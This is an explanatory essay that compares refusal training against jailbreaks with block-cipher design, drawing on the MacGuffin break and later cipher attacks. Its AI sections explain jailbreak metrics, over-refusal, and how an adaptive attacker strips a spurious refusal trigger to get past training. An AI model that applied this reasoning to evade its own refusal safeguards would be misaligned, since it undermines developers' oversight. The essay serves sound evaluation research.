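# Does defending against known attacks leave AI safety training open to new jailbreaks? The warning from cipher design

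## What are block ciphers, refusal training and jailbreaks?

A block cipher is an encryption method that scrambles fixed-size pieces of data using a secret key. Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. The two have little in common technically, but both have to withstand people who are trying to defeat them, and both tend to improve when someone publishes an attack and designers change the system until that attack stops working. In 1994 Vincent Rijmen and Bart Preneel, two cryptographers who had broken a cipher named MacGuffin, warned against modifying a design with only existing attacks in mind. Language model developers do something that looks similar when they collect jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse, and train the next model to refuse them. How far the warning applies to refusal training depends on details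 of both fields.

### Block ciphers

A block is a string of bits of fixed length, and a key is a string of bits that the people communicating keep secret. *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001), in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) specified the cipher in general use today, defines a block cipher as a family of permutations of blocks, with the key selecting one of them. A permutation maps every possible input block to exactly one output block, and no two inputs share an output, so someone who has the key can decrypt by reversing the mapping. AES works on blocks of 128 bits and takes keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits.

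A block cipher scrambles data gradually by repeating a fairly simple step, called a round. Each round mixes in a different round key derived from the main key. AES has 10, 12 or 14 rounds, depending on the key length. DES, the American standard that preceded it, has 16.

Much of the mixing inside a round uses XOR, which gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match, so 1100 XOR 1010 is 0110. Applying XOR with 1010 again turns 0110 back into 1100, so a cipher can use XOR to add key material that the receiver later removes. But a cipher made only of XORs and reshuffled bits would be insecure. Each output bit would be the XOR of certain input and key bits, and an attacker with enough known pairs of input and output could undo the encryption by solving simultaneous equations. Ciphers prevent this with S-boxes, small lookup tables that replace one short string of bits with another in a non-linear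 way, meaning that XORs alone can't reproduce the result. In many ciphers the S-boxes are the only non-linear part, which is why attackers study them closely.

DES and MacGuffin both arrange their rounds in a Feistel structure, named after Horst Feistel, who invented it for an earlier cipher called Lucifer. Schneier and Kelsey (1996), in *Unbalanced Feistel Networks and Block-Cipher Design*, describe the general idea: one part of the block controls the encryption of another part. They call the controlling part the source block and the part that changes the target block. A function F takes the source block and the round key and produces a string as long as the target block. The round XORs that string into the target, leaves the source as it was, and then moves the parts around so that the next round changes different bits. With S for the source, T for the target and k for the round key, one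 round is

new block = (T ⊕ F(S, k)) ‖ S

where ⊕ stands for XOR and ‖ for joining two strings end to end.

For example, take a toy block of eight bits with source 1011 and target 0110, and suppose that F gives 1100 for this source and key. The target becomes 0110 XOR 1100, which is 1010, and the block after the round is 10101011. To decrypt, the receiver reads the unchanged source, 1011, computes F again to get 1100, and XORs that with 1010 to recover the original target, 0110. F never has to run backwards, so designers can make it as complicated as they like.

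The two parts of the block need not be equal. DES splits its 64-bit block in half. MacGuffin, which Matt Blaze and Bruce Schneier designed to introduce the unbalanced version, uses 48 source bits to change 16 target bits in each round. It therefore needs four rounds to change every bit of the block once, while DES needs two.

### What counts as a break

An attacker can break any cipher by brute force, which means trying every key. The work this takes depends on the key's length. DES has a 56-bit key, and Biryukov, in *Block Ciphers and Stream Ciphers*, recounts that in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, demonstrated a machine costing less than $250,000 that could try every key in four days. A 128-bit key has 2^72 times as many possibilities, too many for any machine to try.

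In *A Self-Study Course in Block-Cipher Cryptanalysis*, Schneier defines breaking a cipher as finding a weakness that an attacker can exploit with less work than brute force. If brute force would take 2^128 encryptions, an attack that takes 2^110 is a break. Nobody could carry out that attack, but it needs only about 1/260,000 of the work the designers promised, which is evidence against the design. Cryptanalysts also publish attacks on versions of a cipher with some of the rounds removed. Schneier writes that most breaks begin this way and reach the full cipher later, sometimes after years.

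Designers leave room for this by giving a cipher more rounds than the best known attack can break. The extra rounds are its security margin. Mouha (2021), in *Review of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, lists an attack on seven of the ten rounds of AES with a 128-bit key that takes 2^99 steps. The review also lists attacks on all ten rounds that take about 2^126 steps, so this version of AES is strictly broken by Schneier's definition. But these attacks are only about four times faster than trying every key, and they still search through the keys, only over fewer rounds. Mouha says AES still has "strong support in the cryptographic community", but cautions against reading too much into a security margin, since no single figure measures the security of a cipher. The margin is also measured only against attacks that people have already found.

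### Refusal training

A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text from the internet. At that stage it has no settled tendency to refuse requests. NIST (2025), a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, describes the typical training that follows, using OpenAI's InstructGPT as an example. Developers first train the model to imitate a fairly small set of ideal responses, which are refusals when the request is harmful. People then compare alternative answers, and developers use their choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the people comparing answers preferred a refusal to instructions for a crime, this stage makes refusals more likely.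 Some developers leave out the reward model and train the language model directly on the preferences.

Refusal training adjusts the numbers inside the model so that it is likely to refuse requests resembling those in the training data, rather than giving it a list of forbidden topics. The developer has to hope that new harmful requests will be similar enough to be refused too. When an input gets past the refusals, the developer can add it to the training data with a refusal as the correct answer, which is a form of adversarial training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls training against diverse attacks "a standard but flawed defense", but says developers have made safeguards considerably harder to get around.

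### Jailbreaks and how researchers count them

NIST's taxonomy defines a jailbreak as an attack by the model's own user that is "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". This definition depends on intent, so it includes attacks that fail. For counting, it is more useful to call an input a jailbreak only if it gets a model to answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse, and to call failed attacks attempts.

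There are many jailbreaks. The *Singapore Consensus* mentions one competition that produced over 60,000 exploits against 19 AI systems in commercial use. Researchers sort attacks into families, groups that share one underlying technique. Some attacks come from a computer search over possible inputs, some from people writing by hand, and some from a second language model used to attack the first. The boundaries between families are partly a matter of judgement. An attack that belongs to a known family when families are drawn broadly can count as new when they are drawn narrowly, so any claim that a defence works on "unseen" attacks depends on how the families were drawn.

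Researchers usually measure a defence by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer. Often another language model classifies the answers as harmful or not. Counting every answer other than a refusal as harmful gives a higher rate than counting only answers that would be of some use to a criminal.

A jailbreak's success rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports one technique's success rate per attempt and within 15 queries. Against Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, 11.93% of single attempts succeeded, but within 15 queries the attacker got at least one harmful answer for 44% of the requests. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, the figures were 4.53% and 9%. If the attempts on Claude had been independent, 15 tries would have succeeded for about 85% of the requests. The actual figure is about half that,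 so the successes must have clustered on certain requests.

A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, but it would be useless. Researchers therefore also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model declines. A low attack success rate means little unless the over-refusal rate is also known. That rate depends heavily on which requests are tested. Few models refuse a question about the weather, but a crude defence may block a question about how to kill a frozen computer program because it contains the word "kill". *AttentionSwitch* (2026), which proposes a defence against jailbreaks, reports that 97.68% of benign prompts passed, so about 2% were blocked, but it also reports an over-refusal rate of 10.08%. The second figure presumably comes from a set of harmless prompts that are harder to tell apart from harmful ones.

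### Three degrees of novelty

A claim that a model refuses "new" jailbreaks can mean several things. In the mildest case, the attack uses a technique that the model saw in training, with new wording. A harder test uses a held-out family of attacks, which researchers keep out of training entirely and use only for testing. The most demanding test is an attack that someone designed against the particular defence after studying how it responds.

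Researchers can check new wording and held-out families with a static test, which uses a fixed set of attacks that they collected before the defence existed or without regard to it. Static tests take little effort to run, are repeatable, and allow a fair comparison between defences. An attack designed against the defence requires an adaptive attacker, who changes method in response to what the defence does. This attacker can rework an old technique until it gets past the new defence, without inventing a new family, so the three degrees do not simply measure distance from the training data.

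Suppose, for example, that a developer knows of three families, A, B and C. The developer trains a model to refuse attacks from A and B and keeps C aside. Suppose also that nearly all the attacks in A and B happen to share some surface feature that has nothing to do with why they work, and that the model comes to refuse whenever this feature is present. About a third of the attacks in C lack the feature. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

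| Test | What the model faces | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| New wording | Fresh attacks from A and B | 2% |
| Held-out family | Attacks from C | 30% |
| Attack designed against the defence | Attacks from A, reworked to remove the feature | 90% |

The three figures differ, but all are correct for the same model. The fresh attacks from A and B still carry the feature, so the model refuses almost all of them, and a developer who ran only this test would report a success. Results for family C are mixed. The adaptive attacker notices what triggers the refusals, removes it, and gets through with family A, a technique the model seemed to have learned to refuse.

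NIST's taxonomy says that evaluations of real models measure vulnerability at a particular moment, and that the results may change when someone develops a new attack. It adds that evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck could find.

Ciphers routinely face adaptive attackers. Designers publish a cipher, and cryptanalysts then spend months or years building attacks specifically for it. A language model that has passed only static tests has not faced comparable scrutiny. Yet cryptographers cannot test against undiscovered attacks either. Biryukov writes that when NIST chose AES, resistance to all known attacks was the only objective criterion for the security of the five finalists, and that it could not settle the choice because all five had been designed to meet it. If designers adjust a cipher or a language model until the known attacks fail, what does that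 show about its resistance to attacks not yet known?

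## What did Rijmen and Preneel find in the MacGuffin cipher?

In *Paper available on new cipher*, Blaze (1994) announced MacGuffin to a cryptography mailing list on 1 December 1994 and asked for comments and analysis. He and Schneier were due to present the cipher later that month at a workshop in Leuven, Belgium. An attack on it by Rijmen and Preneel appeared at the same workshop. Their paper, *Cryptanalysis of McGuffin* (1995), concluded that the design was "as vulnerable to differential cryptanalysis as the DES".

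The cipher's designers, Blaze and Schneier, had encouraged others to attack it. *The MacGuffin Block Cipher Algorithm* describes it as primarily a catalyst for discussion. The name comes from film, where a MacGuffin is an object that matters mainly because it sets the plot going. Blaze and Schneier thought the cipher might also prove a practical alternative to DES, but would not recommend it for sensitive data without much more analysis.

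### The design

Blaze and Schneier copied most of MacGuffin from DES so that analysts could concentrate on the differences. The cipher divides its 64-bit block into four 16-bit words. The leftmost word is the target, and the other three are the source. The function F XORs the source with 48 bits of round key and splits the result into eight six-bit groups. Each group enters its own S-box, which returns two bits, and the resulting 16 bits are used to change the target. The words then move one place to the left, and the changed target goes to the right-hand end.

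The designers doubled the number of rounds to 32 because each round changes only half as many bits as a DES round. They also lengthened the key to 128 bits.

The S-boxes also come from DES, with one seemingly small change that turned out to matter a great deal. A DES S-box takes six bits and returns four, but MacGuffin needs only two output bits, so Blaze and Schneier kept the outer two (the first and last) and discarded the middle two. (Schneier and Kelsey later described the kept bits as the two high-order bits, but the tables printed in the design paper match the outer ones.)

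### How a difference passes through an S-box

Biham and Shamir (1990), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, introduced the attack that Rijmen and Preneel used. The attacker must be able to choose plaintexts, the blocks that go into the cipher, and see the ciphertexts that come out. The attacker encrypts two plaintexts that differ in chosen positions and works out how their difference (the XOR of the two values) is likely to change from round to round.

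Differences are useful to an attacker because XORing two values with the same key bits doesn't change the difference between them. For example, the difference between 0110 and 0011 is 0101. XORing both with the key bits 1001 gives 1111 and 1010, whose difference is still 0101, as it would be with any other key bits. Rearranging bits rearranges the difference in a known way, so the attacker is uncertain only about what the S-boxes do to it.

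The attacker can deal with the uncertainty by counting. An S-box with six input bits has 64 possible values for the first input, and once the attacker fixes the input difference, each value determines the second input. The attacker goes through all 64 cases and records how often each output difference occurs. A DES S-box has 16 possible output differences, so each occurs in four cases on average, but the actual counts are uneven. Biham and Shamir show that in the first DES S-box, the input difference 110100 leads to the output difference 0010 in 16 of the 64 cases, while eight output differences never occur. An attacker who predicts 0010 will therefore be right a quarter of the time without knowing anything about the key.

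An attacker can predict the output difference of a single DES S-box with a probability of at most 1/4. In MacGuffin, 1/4 is the average probability, because an S-box with two output bits has only four possible output differences and each occurs on average in 16 cases out of 64.

Discarding two output bits also removed a protection. Biham and Shamir list a DES design rule that changing one input bit of an S-box must change at least two output bits, so two inputs that differ in one bit can never give the same output. The first DES S-box, for example, turns 001100 into 1011 and 001101 into 1101. These outputs differ only in the middle two bits, which MacGuffin discards, so both inputs give 11.

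This helps an attacker. If the S-boxes return the same output for both plaintexts, the round XORs the same bits into both targets, and the difference between the targets doesn't change.

### A pattern that repeats every four rounds

A characteristic is a predicted path of differences through several rounds, together with its probability. Rijmen and Preneel built one for MacGuffin that repeats a block of four rounds, in which the S-boxes behave as predicted with probabilities 20/64, 22/64, 16/64 and 16/64.

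Blaze and Schneier published the cipher's wiring and S-box tables, so one can trace such a block bit by bit. With the bits of each word numbered from 0 to 15, two plaintexts that differ only in bit 6 of the first word, bit 13 of the second and bit 0 of the third give the same four fractions in the same order.

| Round | Word 1 (target) | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | S-box that receives a difference | Chance of identical outputs |
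|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bit 6 | bit 13 | bit 0 | none | eighth | 20/64 |
| 2 | bit 13 | bit 0 | none | bit 6 | fifth | 22/64 |
| 3 | bit 0 | none | bit 6 | bit 13 | first | 16/64 |
| 4 | none | bit 6 | bit 13 | bit 0 | third | 16/64 |

In the first round, the two differing source bits both feed the eighth S-box. The other seven S-boxes receive the same inputs for both plaintexts, so they return the same outputs. The eighth receives different inputs but still returns the same two bits in 20 cases out of 64. When it does, the target words still differ only in bit 6. The words then move one place to the left. The next three rounds work the same way with different S-boxes. After the fourth round, all the words are back in their original positions with their original differences.

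The probability that all four rounds go as predicted is the product of the four fractions:

(20 × 22 × 16 × 16) / 64⁴ = 112,640 / 16,777,216 ≈ 1/149

About one pair in 149 therefore follows the path through four rounds. Because the block ends with the difference it began with, the attacker can chain copies of it. Eight copies cover all 32 rounds, with a probability of (1/149)^8, or about 2^-57.7. Rijmen and Preneel list 2^-57.2 for the best 32-round characteristic. For 27 rounds, repetition alone gives about 2^-48.5, and they list 2^-47.9. The repeating block accounts for nearly all of the result. The small remaining gain presumably comes from the two ends of the characteristic, where the differences don't have to fit the pattern.

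Multiplying the fractions assumes that success in one round does not affect the chance of success in the next. For DES, Biham and Shamir prove that the multiplication is correct on average if all the round keys are random and independent, and treat it as a good approximation for a single real key. The assumption is less reliable for MacGuffin because two of the three source words in any round were also source words in the round before, so successive rounds work on closely related inputs. Schneier and Kelsey note that ciphers of this shape may need a more complicated rule than multiplication. The probabilities for MacGuffin are therefore estimates, and the true values for a particular key could be somewhat higher or lower.

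### From a characteristic to a key

A characteristic lets the attacker test guesses about part of the key. Suppose it predicts the difference just before the last round. The attacker guesses the relevant bits of the last round key, uses the guess to undo the last round for both ciphertexts of a pair, and checks whether the predicted difference appears. The attacker repeats this for many pairs and counts how often the difference appears for each possible guess.

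Biham and Shamir call a pair that followed the characteristic a right pair. Every right pair adds one to the count for the correct guess, while the other pairs add to the counts more or less at random. With enough right pairs, the correct guess stands out, and the attacker can remove the last round and attack the shorter cipher that remains.

The amount of data an attack needs depends on the probability p of its characteristic, because N pairs contain about N × p right pairs. An attacker who wants four right pairs needs about 4/p pairs. Biham and Shamir found that three or four right pairs were usually enough when wrong guesses were easy to tell from the correct one, while noisier attacks took 20 to 40. But p has a much larger effect, because it shrinks by a factor of 149 for every four rounds of MacGuffin. Cryptanalysts therefore compare ciphers by the probability of their best characteristics,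 and use 1/p as a rough measure of the data an attack would need.

The characteristic need not cover the whole cipher. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Biham and Shamir (1993) attack all 16 rounds of DES with a characteristic that covers only 13. They choose the plaintexts in groups so that some pairs in every group have the required difference after the first round, and they handle the last two rounds while testing keys. The 13-round characteristic has probability 2^-47.2, and the attack uses 2^47 chosen plaintexts. At eight bytes each, that is over a million gigabytes that the victim would have to encrypt for the attacker. The attack breaks DES in the academic sense, but it was hardly a practical threat in 1993.

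### MacGuffin compared with DES

Rijmen and Preneel compared a 27-round characteristic of MacGuffin with the 13-round characteristic of DES, and gave figures for both full-round ciphers.

| | DES | MacGuffin |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter characteristic | 2^-47.2 (13 rounds) | 2^-47.9 (27 rounds) |
| Characteristic over all rounds | 2^-62.0 (16 rounds) | 2^-57.2 (32 rounds) |

In the first row, MacGuffin is slightly stronger than DES, since an attacker would need about 1.6 times as many pairs. In the second row it is weaker, since its characteristic over all 32 rounds is about 28 times as likely to hold as the DES characteristic over all 16. "As vulnerable as the DES" is a fair summary of the two rows.

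MacGuffin's longer key makes the result more damaging. Trying every DES key takes 2^56 encryptions, so an attack that needs 2^47 plaintexts saves a useful but limited amount of work. Trying every MacGuffin key would take 2^128. If an attacker can find the key with about 2^50 encryptions, most of the extra key length adds no security against someone who can collect that much data.

Schneier and Kelsey's later work on unbalanced ciphers makes the weakness a little surprising. They prove that a difference must enter the S-boxes in at least three quarters of MacGuffin's rounds, or 24 rounds, compared with at least half of DES's, or 8 rounds. The characteristic can fail in any of these rounds, so judged on structure alone, MacGuffin should have been the stronger cipher.

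MacGuffin's weaker S-boxes cancelled this advantage. The DES characteristic repeats a block of two rounds. In one round, no difference enters the S-boxes, so the probability does not fall. In the other, different inputs must produce identical outputs, which the DES design rules allow only if the differences enter at least three neighbouring S-boxes at once. Biham and Shamir put the best probability of this at about 1/234. In MacGuffin, a single S-box is enough. Averaged over the repeating block, each round of DES reduces the probability by a factor of about 15, and each round of MacGuffin by a factor of about 3.5. Two MacGuffin rounds reduce it by a factor of about 12, so doubling the number of rounds did not quite make up for the weaker S-boxes. In 1996, Schneier and Kelsey also attributed the attack to the size and contents of the S-boxes.

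The DES S-boxes were easy to weaken because their designers had fitted them closely to the rest of the cipher. Shortly before Biham and Shamir's 1993 book went to press, Don Coppersmith, who had been on the DES design team at IBM, revealed that the team knew about differential cryptanalysis in 1974 and had chosen the S-boxes and the rearrangement of bits to resist it. Biham and Shamir had found in 1990 that reordering the eight S-boxes, without changing their contents, could reduce their attack on 16 rounds from 2^58 steps to about 2^46. MacGuffin kept parts of the S-boxes but changed the number of output bits and the wiring around them.

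Rijmen and Preneel also looked at linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui had published in 1993. This attack looks for a relation between input, output and key bits, built only from XORs, that holds slightly more or less than half the time. The attacker collects plaintexts, which can be arbitrary, with their ciphertexts and checks whether the relation's input and output bits XOR to 0 in more or less than half of the pairs. The number of plaintexts needed is inversely proportional to the square of the relation's deviation from one half, so a deviation one tenth as large needs a hundred times as many.

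MacGuffin resisted linear cryptanalysis much better than DES. The textbook chapter *Foundations of Linear Cryptanalysis* gives about 2^43 known plaintexts for Matsui's attack on DES. Rijmen and Preneel estimated that a linear attack on MacGuffin would need about 2^58.6, which is some 50,000 times as many and one in every 42 possible blocks. The smaller S-boxes presumably helped, because there are only three ways to combine two output bits by XOR, compared with 15 for four bits, so an attacker has fewer relations to choose from. The same change seems to have weakened MacGuffin against differential cryptanalysis.

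### The attempted repair

After tracing the weakness to the S-boxes, Rijmen and Preneel tried to improve them. They kept MacGuffin's structure and its DES S-boxes but changed which of the four output bits the cipher uses. They tried twelve of the 128 possible choices.

The best of the twelve lowered the probability of the 27-round characteristic from 2^-47.9 to 2^-50.8, so an attacker would need about 7.5 times as much data. The new probability was about one-twelfth that of the 13-round characteristic of DES. Resistance to linear cryptanalysis stayed about the same. By these two measures the altered cipher was better than the original, and it was no slower.

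The gain was still modest, since a factor of 7.5 over 27 rounds is about 8% per round. Adding four rounds to the original cipher would have multiplied the data an attacker needs by about 149, for an eighth more encryption work. Changing the output bits could help only to a limited extent, because an S-box with two output bits produces each output difference a quarter of the time on average, whichever two bits the designer keeps. One of the 116 untried choices might have done better than the twelve tried, but that average would have been the same.

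MacGuffin used the DES S-boxes from the start, and Rijmen and Preneel experimented with a different selection of their output bits. They searched through variants of a new design and picked the one that scored best against a known attack. A common summary of their paper wrongly says that they replaced MacGuffin's S-boxes with those of DES and found the result slightly stronger. This error makes the repair look like a return to a well-tested component.

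### The scope of the warning

In one sentence of their conclusion, Rijmen and Preneel caution against modifying a scheme "with only existing attacks in mind". They probably meant this as a qualification of their own repair. They had selected an S-box variant by measuring its resistance to differential cryptanalysis and had then checked it against linear cryptanalysis, but they had not measured its resistance to any other attack.

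The word "only" limits what they advised against. They did not suggest that designers should ignore known attacks, which would have made little sense in a paper that otherwise consists of applying two such attacks to a new cipher. They also did not say that the altered version was insecure. They presented no new attack on it and did not show that choosing different output bits had introduced a weakness that the original lacked.

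The sentence could support two claims. The weaker is that a cipher's resistance to the attacks used in tuning it is little evidence that it will resist others. On this reading, the modification may do no harm, but it should not reassure the designer much. The stronger claim is that tuning a cipher against known attacks tends to make it more vulnerable to unknown ones, for instance by limiting the designer's other choices or by introducing regularities that someone can later exploit. The wording fits the weaker claim, while the stronger one would need evidence that the paper does not contain.

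MacGuffin fell to a technique that Biham and Shamir had published four years earlier, and its designers had altered DES to explore a new structure, not to stop a particular attack. The break shows that a component can lose its resistance to a known attack when someone moves it into a new setting, and that a careful analyst can discover this within weeks. That is a good reason to test every modification against existing attacks, but the warning concerns attacks that nobody could have tested at the time. Evidence for it has to come from ciphers that designers built or repaired against the attacks of their day, and that cryptanalysts later attacked in new ways.

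## Did ciphers built against known attacks fall to new ones?

Some did, and a few collapsed completely, while others lost little or no strength. A break need not be practical, so the amount of damage each attack did matters. Whether the attack was new also matters, because a cipher that fails against an attack its designers meant to stop is evidence only of poor testing.

### DES and linear cryptanalysis

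*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) explains why the IBM team kept its early knowledge of differential cryptanalysis secret. After discussions with the National Security Agency, the team concluded that publishing the design criteria would reveal a technique that worked against many ciphers, and that the United States would then lose its lead in cryptography. Many outsiders suspected that the secrecy concealed a deliberate weakness.

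Most of the criteria were meant to make differences spread. An S-box is active if its two inputs differ, and each active S-box in DES multiplies the probability of a characteristic by at most 1/4. Other rules, including some for the wiring between S-boxes, ensure that many S-boxes are active. The team aimed for an average of at least 1.6 active S-boxes per round. Over 13 rounds, that makes about 21 active S-boxes and a probability of at most about 2^-42. The best characteristic Biham and Shamir found had an even lower probability, 2^-47.2.

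Matsui's linear attack of 1993 needs only a sixteenth as many plaintexts as the differential attack, and the attacker does not have to choose them. The IBM team had considered linearity, and one of its criteria required that no single output bit of an S-box be close to an XOR of input bits. That rule does not cover combinations of output bits, which Matsui's attack can exploit. *Block Ciphers*, Knudsen's 1994 doctoral thesis, lists the relations the attack uses. The strongest links one input bit of the fifth S-box to the XOR of all four output bits, and it fails for 52 of the 64 possible inputs.

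DES could have resisted both differential and linear cryptanalysis. Biryukov notes that simply reordering the S-boxes would have stopped the linear attack without weakening the defence against the differential one, which suggests that the designers did not know about linear cryptanalysis.

The damage was mostly theoretical. An attacker would have to collect 2^43 blocks, about 70 terabytes, all encrypted under one key. Knudsen judged this no more practical than trying every key, because an attacker can speed up a key search by buying more machines but can collect data only as fast as the victim encrypts it. DES eventually became unusable because its 56-bit key was too short.

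FEAL, a cipher that the Japanese company NTT proposed as a more secure substitute for DES, was designed without the secret knowledge that went into DES. In *Recent Developments in the Design of Conventional Cryptographic Algorithms*, Preneel, Rijmen and Bosselaers (1998) list an attack on FEAL's eight-round version that combines differential and linear cryptanalysis and needs only twelve chosen plaintexts and 35 days of computer time. DES was still open to a new attack after its designers prepared for a known one, but FEAL did far worse without that preparation.

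### Repairs after differential cryptanalysis

After differential cryptanalysis became public, other designers openly tried to defend against it, as IBM had done in secret. Kwangjo Kim proposed new S-boxes for DES, chosen by five criteria that included resistance to differential attacks. The resulting cipher, s2-DES, was otherwise identical to DES.

Knudsen found the redesigned cipher much easier to attack than DES. Different inputs to a round can give identical outputs when the differences enter only two neighbouring S-boxes, rather than three as in DES, and this happens with probability about 1/51 instead of 1/234. A 13-round characteristic needs it to happen six times, so the characteristic's probability rises to about 2^-34, and an attacker would need about 2^35 chosen plaintexts instead of 2^47. The new design criteria had left out some of the properties that protected DES. The redesign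 was a bad repair, but it failed against the old attack, differential cryptanalysis, so it is no evidence about unforeseen attacks.

A second attempt, s3-DES, did better. Two different inputs to a round can give the same output only if differences enter all eight S-boxes, which rules out the short repeating pattern that Biham and Shamir used. Knudsen found a longer pattern that extends to 13 rounds with probability 2^-66.5. This was almost 2^30 times as likely as the designers had estimated, but still too unlikely for an attack.

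The new S-boxes improved encryption but made the cipher weaker for another use, building hash functions. A hash function reduces data of any length to a short fingerprint, and an attacker tries to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. Knudsen found characteristics of s3-DES that were much better for this attack than those of DES.

LOKI, another alternative to DES, was similarly revised as LOKI'91 after cryptanalysts found weaknesses in the first version. The revision resisted differential attacks, which it was meant to address. Knudsen proved that no 13-round characteristic of LOKI'91 has a probability above 2^-63, which is too low for a differential attack on the full 16 rounds. But the procedure that derives the round keys had a flaw. For almost every key, there is a second key that shares 14 of its 16 round keys, so an attacker can test related keys together. Combined with another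 symmetry of the cipher, this cuts the search for a 64-bit key by almost a factor of four, a loss of about two bits of security, given about 2^33 chosen plaintexts.

IDEA is a more direct counterexample to a strong reading of the warning. Its designers made a small change to an earlier cipher, PES, specifically to resist one known attack, differential cryptanalysis, and the result has held up well. *Cryptanalytic Progress*, by Kelsey, Ferguson and colleagues, reports attacks on two of IDEA's 8.5 rounds in 1993, 3.5 in 1997 and 4.5 in 1999, each using a different method. A small class of weak keys is easy to recover, but for ordinary keys an attack on the full cipher came only in 2012, and it took about 2^126 steps instead of 2^128.

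### Proofs against one kind of attack

A designer who searches for good characteristics may overlook the best one, as happened with s3-DES. A proof removes this risk. Kaisa Nyberg and Lars Knudsen designed one of the first ciphers with a proof of security against ordinary differential cryptanalysis. It has a 64-bit block and six Feistel rounds, each with an independent 33-bit key. The function F cubes its input, treating it as a 33-bit element of a finite field, a number system in which addition is XOR.

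Cubing spreads differences about as evenly as possible. For any input difference, each output difference occurs for at most two of the 2^33 inputs. F then discards one output bit, which raises the two to four. An attacker can therefore predict the output difference of F with a probability of at most 4/2^33, or 2^-31. Over four or more rounds, the attacker has to make at least two such predictions. Allowing for two ways in which this can happen, the probability is at most

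2 × (2^-31)² = 2^-61

averaged over the round keys. Even an attacker who encrypted all 2^64 possible blocks could expect no more than about four right pairs.

In 1997 Thomas Jakobsen and Knudsen broke the cipher with 512 chosen plaintexts (four kilobytes of data) and about 2^41 steps. They used higher-order differential cryptanalysis, which takes differences of differences. For example, the squares 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 have differences 1, 3, 5, 7. The differences between those are all 2, and taking differences a third time gives only zeros. Taking differences d + 1 times reduces any polynomial of degree d to zero. For functions of bits, taking differences k times means XORing the outputs for 2^k related inputs.

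Each output bit of the cubing function is a polynomial of degree 2 in the input bits. The attacker holds one half of the block fixed and varies the other. The first round only XORs a constant into the varying half, and each of the next three rounds at most doubles the degree, to 2, 4 and then 8. Taking differences nine times, which requires 2^9 = 512 inputs, therefore gives zero for one half of the block, whatever the key. The fifth round leaves that half unchanged, because a Feistel round alters only the other one. The attacker guesses the 33-bit key of the sixth round, undoes that round for all 512 ciphertexts, and checks whether the resulting values of that half XOR to zero.

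The proof was correct, but it covered only attacks that follow pairs of plaintexts, and the new attack follows larger sets. The case also gives some support to the stronger claim that tuning a cipher against known attacks can make it more vulnerable to others. The low degree of cubing made the new attack possible, and it is also why cubing spreads differences so evenly. Cubing is quadratic in the input bits, so its differences are linear, and linear functions are very regular.

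The designers could have avoided this by using inversion, which sends x to 1/x, spreads differences almost as well as cubing, and has a much higher degree. Before the break, Knudsen warned in *Practically secure Feistel ciphers* that using only cubing and linear operations might be dangerous because of the low degree.

COCONUT98 also had a proof of security against ordinary differential attacks. In 1999 David Wagner broke it with the boomerang attack, which uses separate differential characteristics for the two halves of the cipher. The attacker encrypts two plaintexts with a chosen difference, XORs a second chosen difference into both ciphertexts, and gets the results decrypted. If the characteristics hold, the two new plaintexts have the same difference as the original pair.

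If each half of the cipher had a characteristic with probability 1/16 (an invented figure), the boomerang would succeed about once in 16^4 = 65,536 attempts, because it needs both characteristics to hold twice. The two characteristics need not fit together in the middle, so the cipher might still have no useful characteristic across its full length. Proving that it has none therefore does not rule out a boomerang attack. Biryukov describes the attack on COCONUT98 as practical, although the attacker must be able to obtain decryptions as well as encryptions.

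In 1998, between these two breaks, Rijmen and Preneel wrote in a survey with Antoon Bosselaers that proof of security against one or two important attacks does not make a cipher secure, and gave a variant of the Nyberg-Knudsen cipher as an example. They also warned that when designers change a cipher to avoid certain attacks, improved versions of those attacks may still work. Yet they called such proofs "a first step in the right direction". The survey's position is more careful than the sentence in the MacGuffin paper, and it fits the weaker claim.

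Knudsen had made the same point with ciphers that he designed to be insecure. One has a 64-bit block and 16 rounds. By his estimates, a differential attack would need 2^48 chosen plaintexts and a linear attack 2^56 known ones, both more than DES requires. But its round function processes each byte separately, and nothing mixes the bytes, so the cipher consists of four independent ciphers with 16-bit blocks. With 65,536 well-chosen plaintexts, an attacker could write out complete tables for all four and decrypt anything without knowing the key. Mixing the bytes would prevent this, but neither estimate reveals the problem.

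### Square, MISTY1 and AES

Daemen, Knudsen and Rijmen found a new attack on their cipher Square before they published the design. *The Block Cipher Square* gives strong bounds against both differential and linear cryptanalysis. Any characteristic over four rounds has at least 25 active S-boxes, each with a probability of at most 2^-6, so its total probability is at most 2^-150. With a 128-bit block, a characteristic with a probability below about 2^-127 is useless to an attacker, so six rounds seemed sufficient.

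The new attack uses 256 plaintexts that take every possible value in one byte and agree in the other fifteen. After three rounds, the 256 values in each byte XOR to zero, whatever the key. The attacker can guess parts of the later round keys, undo those rounds and check whether the values XOR to zero. A six-round version needs 2^32 chosen plaintexts and 2^72 steps, far fewer than the 2^128 needed to try every key. The attack works for any choice of S-box, so better S-boxes would not have helped. The designers concluded that the cipher needed at least seven rounds and chose eight.

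Attacks of this type, now called integral attacks, later broke MISTY1, which Matsui had designed with proven resistance to differential and linear cryptanalysis. In 1998, Preneel and colleagues knew of no attack on it. MISTY1 had lasted about eighteen years when Yosuke Todo broke all eight rounds in 2015. Within a month, Achiya Bar-On had reduced the work to about 2^69.5 steps, compared with 2^128 for trying every key. But the attack needs all 2^64 possible blocks. Anyone with that much data could already decrypt everything under that key by looking up each block, so the break posed no practical threat.

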